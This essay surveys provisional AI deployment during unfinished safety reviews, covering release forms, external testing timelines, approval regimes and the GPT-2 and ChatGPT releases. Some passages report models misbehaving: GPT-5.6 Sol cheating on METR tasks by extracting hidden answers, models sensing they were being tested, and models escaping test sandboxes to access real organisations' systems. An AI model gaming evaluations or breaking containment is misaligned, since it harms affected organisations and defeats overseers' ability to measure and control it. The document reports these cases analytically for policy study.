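# Provisional deployment of AI systems while their safety review is unfinished

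## What provisional deployment is and what an unfinished review leaves open

Provisional deployment means letting people outside the development team use an AI system before its safety review is complete, on the understanding that the developer may change or withdraw their access. The safety review is the set of tests, judgements and sign-offs, by the developer or outsiders, that determine whether and how a system is released. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use several names for provisional releases, including research preview, limited preview and staged rollout.

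Provisional deployment began before chatbots became popular. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms with outside partners during that time (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). Regulators in other fields also grant provisional approvals, for example for drugs and pesticides.

### The forms of release

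The usual way of ordering releases also comes from Solaiman's paper, which places systems from 2018 to 2022 on a gradient of six levels: fully closed; gradual or staged; hosted, where people use the model through the developer's site; access through an API, where programmers send it requests over the internet; downloadable; and fully open, where the training data and code are also released. More open releases let outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over the risks. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can track users, limit their requests and revoke their access. Once people can download the model, misuse is hard to trace and users can remove the content filters.

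The gradient measures how much of a system the developer releases. The names in product announcements also reflect how finished the developer considers the model. The forms below are arranged roughly by reach, and "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Form of release | Who can use the system | What the developer can still observe | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
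| Internal use | The company's own staff | All use, if it keeps logs | The whole model |
| Limited preview | Named or vetted users | Requests and answers from known organisations | One user's access, or everyone's |
| Research preview open to all | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, mostly from strangers | Accounts, features or the whole service |
| Staged rollout | A group that widens by number of users, capability or model size | Whatever the current stage allows | The next stage, and earlier ones if the model stayed on its servers |
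| General availability | All ordinary customers | Requests and answers, within privacy terms and contracts | The service, at a cost to customers who rely on it |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing | No copy that someone already has |

Internal use counts as provisional deployment only once it spreads beyond the team that built the model. Outsiders know less about this form than any other. Companies often give their most advanced systems to their own staff first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that they may largely lack internal rules for this step.

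Access to a limited preview can spread beyond the approved users. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully see whether those users share their passwords. The model's weights can also become public without the developer intending it. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, and someone leaked the weights twelve days later.

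Labels don't reliably show who can use a system or whether it had a preview. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview that anyone could join, whereas AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced a model that only organisations on an allow-list could use. A release with no provisional label may also have followed a preview. OpenAI (2026), for example, collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing it. Reach in the table means who could in principle use a system. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes this availability from what people can use in practice, which depends on their resources and skills, so a very large open-weights model may have far fewer users than a free chatbot.

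What a developer can observe after general release depends on the terms of the release. The brokerage Upstox reported that when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it required business customers' data to be retained for 30 days for safety and security purposes. Without a rule like this, a developer that learns of a new form of misuse may have no records to search for it.

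### What a safety review contains

Developers describe their reviews in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover mostly the same topics.

Both companies test for dangerous capabilities: whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out AI research on its own. Anthropic runs these tests on several snapshots of the model taken during training and uses the highest score from any of them. The snapshots include "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

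The next tests cover the safeguards, which are measures around or inside a model that block, detect or discourage harmful use. Testers try to get past them with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Outside experts also try to make the system fail, a practice called red-teaming.

The review ends in a release decision. At Anthropic, specialist teams write a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticises the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide which level of protection the model needs. Anthropic consulted external experts on the results but made the decision itself.

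That decision involves more judgement than outsiders can easily see. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen staff. Eleven thought such a replacement unlikely within three months, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with the last five, found that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had grown more pessimistic on reflection, and recorded the result as none out of sixteen. It describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven. The conclusion may well have been right, and Anthropic openly called this case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, but a review of this kind rests on a few people's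 opinions at its most important point, even when it is called complete.

Ziosi and colleagues observe that many assessments companies call external are hybrids, in which the developer picks and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to veto publication. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

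### What "unfinished" can mean

A review with this many parts can be incomplete in quite different ways, and people who argue over a release often have different ones in mind.

A system may be provisionally deployed while its safety tests are still running. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and wrote that testing would continue during the preview. In the card for general release, published thirteen days later, OpenAI wrote that testing would continue during deployment. If testing never stops, ongoing testing cannot by itself mark a release as provisional. There also has to be some particular test that must be completed before the wider release.

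The developer may also have finished its tests but not yet published the results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its report on the risk of sabotage by the model five days later, although it had already prepared the report at launch. METR's external review of that report is dated March, when customers had been using the model for more than three weeks. Google's late publication of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in 2025 is a better-known example.

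An outside reviewer may have given no verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, received two versions of Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo doubted that its results would mean much. Better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model. The news site The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, could not verify how well the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 held up.

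Lastly, a developer may know well enough what a model can do but lack safeguards it trusts for general release. This was the case with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By June, Anthropic had released one new model in two forms, with different safeguards determining who may use each. Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A single system card covers both.

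A critic can be right that a company released a model before the safety work was done, even if the company is also right that it completed its review. On the day Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic could truthfully call its safety evaluation the most comprehensive it had attempted, but nobody outside the company had read the sabotage report and Apollo had reached no conclusion.

The same thing happened in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, summarising a Financial Times story, says that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before release, though similar American organisations had received it. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, argued that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments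 should make testing mandatory. Anthropic had limited the model to approved partners, but that does not address Newton-Rex's complaint, which was about who had checked it.

When a test result is missing, outsiders often cannot tell whether no test took place or the result was simply not published. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister, asked in January 2026 which companies' models AISI had tested before release, replied that the government gives no running commentary.

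### How long testing before release has lasted

Companies rarely disclose how much time outside testers get. The Substack writer miclchen collected figures from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure of three working days for Opus 4.6 comes directly from Anthropic's system card. CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

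| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
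| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days of evaluation as appropriate for most serious risks. None of the evaluations in the table lasted that long, though METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer xAI reported giving outside testers, whom it did not name, more than five weeks in one case.

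METR's own periods went from six days to three weeks and then down to two weeks, so they show no trend. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, but nobody has published how long those experts had the model, so the recruitment date can't establish a decline. The figures also cover only part of the review, since developers run their own tests throughout training.

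Anthropic disclosed that its engineers, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company judged the risk small in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle influence its own test results this way.

More time would let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But it would not settle everything, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR had access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The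 estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. It still judged, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model fell short of OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Three positions and the questions between them

If a review can end with a result like that, someone has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime. One option is pre-deployment approval, in which nobody outside gets the system until a reviewer with the power to refuse approves it. Another is to release the system early and correct faults as they appear, on the ground that ordinary use exposes faults no laboratory test will find. A third is to give a limited group access under conditions and widen that access as the review progresses.

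Their disagreement comes down to four questions of fact and authority. The first is how much reviewers learn from a provisional release that they could not have learned from tests. If they learn little, early release loses its main justification. The second is how far a developer can reverse a release that goes wrong. The third is how often a provisional release becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A limited preview that always widens on schedule is only a slower general release. The fourth is who decides when the provisional period ends. OpenAI, whose model was under review, gave its GPT-5.6 partners a time frame, telling them to expect general availability "in the coming weeks".

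## The case for approval before release

An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts that it is safe and effective. Supporters of pre-deployment approval want a similar rule for the most capable AI systems. A developer could not release its system until it had shown that the system was safe enough, and a reviewer outside the company could refuse approval.

Approval before release had early support within the industry. In 2023, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the US Senate that the company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked for a licensing regime. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though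 not every author endorsed every claim. The paper favoured licences only for "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and said that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Some later proposals go further, such as the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others ask for less, such as Ed Newton-Rex's call for mandatory government testing. A government tester could publish a damning result but, unlike a body whose approval was required, could not stop the release.

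### How an approval scheme would work

An approval scheme needs a rule for deciding which models it covers before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models trained on more than a very large amount of computing power. They concede that this is a rough guide, because better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing. A threshold based on measured ability, like the one US Executive Order 14409 uses for hacking, fits the risk more closely, but nobody can apply such a threshold until the developer has built and tested the model.

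Some proposals add a checkpoint earlier than release. *Certified Safe* proposes one checkpoint before a large training run and another before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulating development as well, because thieves can steal a model before its release and because companies often use models internally or give them to paid testers well before a public launch.

The developer then submits its evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, would require documentation of the model and its training data, an evaluation of the model's capabilities and a risk assessment. Third parties would audit the model, and the regulator could examine the evidence directly. Compulsory industry fees would fund the regulator, which would hire the outside assessors, so developers would no longer pick and pay their own, as they often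 do now.

Approving AI systems before release would take a lot of people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 18,000 staff and a budget of around $8 billion, roughly half of it from fees, while Britain's nuclear regulator has about 700 staff. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise comes to depend on the companies it regulates. The FDA has had this problem too. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over one five-year period.

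The reviewer can approve the model, refuse it, ask for more evidence or approve it with extra safeguards. This decision is the hardest part of the scheme to design, because nobody has agreed on what evidence is sufficient. If the developer carries the burden of proof, an inconclusive measurement like METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon counts against release. A strict reviewer might then approve no frontier model at all, while a lenient one would approve models on the same uncertain evidence that companies rely on now. Later work by the Ada Lovelace Institute adds to the difficulty. As ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports, its researchers concluded that evaluations cannot establish on their own that a product built on a foundation model is safe. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build products.)

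Approval would come with conditions. In Anderljung and colleagues' scheme, a developer keeps its licence only while it meets the safety standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to report incidents and near misses, and wants regulators to be able to make them restrict, suspend or retire a model.

A developer that is refused approval also needs a way to appeal. A drug company can supply the missing evidence and reapply, ask the FDA for a hearing, and finally go to court. An AI scheme would need a much faster procedure, since a competitor's model may overtake the refused one within months.

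### The drug model and where AI departs from it

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing calls since 2023 for scrutiny of AI before it reaches the market. Many proponents point to the FDA, which gained its powers in response to a series of disasters.

The first federal drug law, in 1906, prohibited trade between states in adulterated and mislabelled drugs but required no approval. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend.

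Thalidomide nearly reached the American market under a rule that let a company sell a new drug unless the FDA objected before a deadline. The manufacturer applied in 1960, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held the drug back by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors in Europe had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's approval, however long that took, and had to show that its drug was effective as well as safe.

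For AI, this difference matters more than whether a scheme is called "approval". A scheme that lets a developer release its model if the reviewer has not answered by a deadline resembles the 1938 law. The developer can then release the model because the regulator was too overworked to answer in time.

Thalidomide reached about 20,000 Americans without approval after its manufacturer sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials. A 1962 law brought such trials under the FDA's control. A drug now passes through three phases of human testing: fewer than 100 people for several months, then up to several hundred for as long as two years, then up to 3,000 for one to four years. The FDA must agree to the design beforehand. By comparison, outside testers of AI systems have mostly had between a few days and three weeks to test a model.

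Volunteers use a drug a good deal before it is approved, with their consent and under a plan that the regulator has accepted. This weakens the objection that approval relies on laboratory tests, which miss what happens in ordinary use. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the approval process for AI also include trials in real-world conditions. But a supervised trial with 3,000 volunteers may be less informative about a chatbot than about a pill, because someone looking for a way to misuse a model won't behave like a volunteer.

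AI also differs from drugs in that developers may change a model or its safeguards every week, while a pill's formula is fixed. A full review of each change would be unworkable, but the FDA already has an alternative for medical software. A company can agree in advance on a plan of permitted changes and make them without a new approval. It can also get a quicker review by showing that a device resembles one already on the market. A known weakness of this shortcut is what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "predicate creep", in which each device resembles its predecessor, but after several generations the newest one may differ greatly from any that went through a full review. The same could happen with a series of small model updates.

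The FDA reviews a drug or device for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. To address this, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a second approval in high-risk fields such as medicine, where a regulator would review the finished product. That would leave the reviewer of the underlying model to assess the risks that do not depend on a particular product, such as help with weapons.

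A drug maker can stop production and recall unsold stock, but people can keep copying an AI model after its release. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues also found that other groups commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years, even when the developer keeps the weights private. Copying makes review before release more valuable, because the developer cannot undo a mistake. But because other groups can reproduce results, one country's refusal to approve a model may only delay the capability.

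### Why supporters want refusal to be the default

The main argument is that some harms are permanent. Suppose a model has a serious fault with probability *p*, and a longer review would find it with probability *q*. If nobody finds the fault before release, it will do harm *H*, and withdrawing the model would prevent a share *r* of that harm. On average, waiting for the review prevents harm of *p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. This can be weighed against *D*, the benefit that people would have had from the model in the meantime.

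If a system has a 1% chance of a fault, a review would find half of such faults, and the system could not be withdrawn after release, then waiting is worthwhile when the fault would do more than 200 times as much harm as the delay. If withdrawal could prevent 90% of the harm, the threshold rises to 2,000 times. Supporters of approval have in mind cases such as a system helping someone build a biological weapon, where the harm would be enormous and withdrawal would come too late. The argument is much weaker for a hosted chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice.

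The case for approval before release also depends on the review finding faults that the developer would otherwise miss. Anderljung and colleagues concede that whether a model's output does harm may depend almost entirely on circumstances that nobody can see during development. For example, a model that writes persuasive text can be used for a company's newsletter or a propaganda campaign. They also note that models can behave differently in testing and in use. If ordinary use is the only way to find most serious faults, *q* is small and waiting achieves little.

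Delay also does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Anderljung and colleagues worry that badly designed AI rules would slow safety research.

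A second argument is that requiring approval removes much of the competitive penalty for waiting, at least among companies that sell in the same market, because the rule holds back all of them. Without such a rule, a developer that waits bears the cost of the delay alone, while everyone benefits if it avoids a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a training environment, and that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

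Approval may also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute links the expense of FDA approval to monopolies and high drug prices. It suggests lighter requirements for small AI developers with few users. The objection is weaker if the scheme covers only the largest models, whose developers already spend heavily on training. But if the threshold for requiring approval stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, smaller companies would gradually fall under rules written for large ones.

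Supporters also argue that a reviewer has the most influence before a product has users, while the company still needs its approval. AISI, which relies on companies to volunteer, has no approval to withhold. A former FDA chief counsel told the Ada Lovelace Institute that because companies must prove their case, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". Once a product is on sale, the company has less reason to volunteer information, and withdrawing the product means taking it away from people who rely on it. One test of this claim is accelerated approval, which lets American drug companies sell some medicines before finishing the studies meant to confirm their benefit.

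### China's filing regime

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop models without offering them to that public are exempt. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, the provider waits for the CAC to accept the filing before opening the service to everyone.

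In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set out what providers must check. Its document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The main numerical requirements are these:

| What the provider checks | Minimum size of the check | Required result |
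|---|---|---|
| Training data, sampled by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last requirement stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The model must answer some questions about China's political system and history. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

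The CAC's local offices review the results and run their own tests. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials had audited it in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time, without a clear explanation, and the process took months. Even under this system, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023, before it received approval and opened it to the general public on 31 August.

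The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. An approval regime can evidently handle hundreds of services without halting an industry. Chinese companies still compete under China's regime, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of reasoning.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for the kind of approval that Anderljung and colleagues propose, because the Chinese checks mostly concern what a service says. A model could meet every requirement in the table and still be able to help someone break into a power company. Critics also object that the regime amounts to censorship, and the published criteria largely support this. Political content heads the list of risks, and Chinese chatbots routinely refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A government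 with the power to keep dangerous models off the market can also block models that answer truthfully about the country's history. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for each rejection and allowing appeals to independent courts would make this harder, but would also slow approval.

### Harm during testing

A model under review can do harm before anyone approves it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

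Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. All four occurred in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

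A similar problem arose at AISI, an official tester, which deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since ended the practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way past warning signs and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

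Testers switch off a model's safeguards in such exercises to learn what it can do without them. A scheme that requires more dangerous-capability tests, by more organisations, will create more occasions for this kind of accident unless it also regulates the testing. Anderljung and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions.

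The fourth incident, in January 2026, also shows that a review can miss evidence that is already available. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. During the review, the logs already contained evidence of how the model behaved on real systems, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A longer review might have found it, but only if someone had thought to check the logs.

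### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a rule that would apply before release. AI developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin reports that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

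Like approval before release, Altman and Brockman's proposal makes stopping the default and puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it has no reviewer. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that did not. The licensing that Altman supported in 2023 would have given those tasks to a government.

One proposed measure is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. In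 a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and criticising loss as the basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more heavily on reinforcement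 learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Companies could also manipulate the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

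Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, and the company chose the length of both itself. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

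## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Supporters of early release think that keeping a finished model inside the company is also risky, because nobody outside learns how it behaves or prepares for what comes after it. Under their policy, called iterative deployment, a developer releases each system while the harm it could do is still modest, watches how people use it, and corrects faults before releasing something more powerful, so society adapts gradually.

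OpenAI, the policy's best-known advocate, made an early case for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant systems generally smarter than humans. The company wanted experience with weaker systems so that it would not have only "one shot to get it right" with a powerful one. It also noted that most expert predictions in new fields like AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without trying things out.

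Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy to a view the company had come to hold, that AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AGI instead arrives as a sudden break, today's systems are useful mainly as practice, and a developer should treat them with more caution than their power seems to warrant. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that iterative deployment was controversial at first but had become the industry standard.

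Anthropic used the same reasoning when it released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. It judged it better to introduce this ability while its models needed only the safeguards of its second safety level than to add it later to a model with much more serious risks.

The earlier comparison weighed the harm that waiting prevents against *D*, the benefit that people lose during the wait. Supporters of early release also count *L*, the harm that lessons from use will prevent in later systems, and they favour release when *D* + *L* is larger than the harm that waiting would prevent. *L* should include only lessons that the developer could not have learned from more testing or a small trial, and it is zero if the developer ignores those lessons.

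### The GPT-2 staged release

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue an opening passage for several paragraphs, often coherently. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

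OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May. Model sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They are OpenAI's later counts, which are slightly higher than those in its first posts.

| Month in 2019 | Size released | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a paper, but withheld the training data and code |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and offered the larger two to research partners |
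| August | 774 million | Published a first report and a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2 text |

In May OpenAI said that at each stage it was weighing how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would build something similar, what use and misuse it could see or infer, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to release the largest one.

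Cornell University studied whether people believed text written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported that readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

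OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but the company thought a detector used alone might need 99.9% accuracy or better. Suppose 100 of 10,000 product reviews are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine reviews, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9%, only about one in eleven would be wrong.

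The company also watched online forums for signs of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They attributed the early discussion to press coverage. Watching forums let them observe amateurs and moderately skilled programmers but not state-backed groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

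OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November because its output was only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public, and the company had found no strong evidence of misuse. The release would also help research on detecting generated text. Withholding the model protected less than before, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and others had since released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its plan for a staged release partly to give other developers a complete example to study.

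OpenAI's staged release is weaker evidence for learning from use than its reputation suggests. The most informative results came from partners and in-house experiments, which OpenAI could have run without a public release. Public use mostly added a record of harmless applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, with no visible misuse. Nothing OpenAI found led it to stop or reverse a stage.

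OpenAI also chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of the field, raised the worry that auditors in a staged release may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" pick the auditors instead.

Current and former OpenAI staff have since disagreed about what the episode meant. The company's 2025 statement gave GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, replied that the gradual release already was iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports that he also objected that the new account favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that nevertheless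 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. But the lack of harm afterwards cannot show that the caution was excessive, because in February 2019 nobody knew how convincing readers would find the text, and finding out took months.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in its iterative deployment and said the purpose was to get feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The service was free "during the research preview". The company warned that ChatGPT would sometimes give plausible but wrong answers or follow harmful instructions, and that its content filter would miss some unsafe material and block some safe material. It offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports. It did not give an end date for the preview or say what finding would end it.

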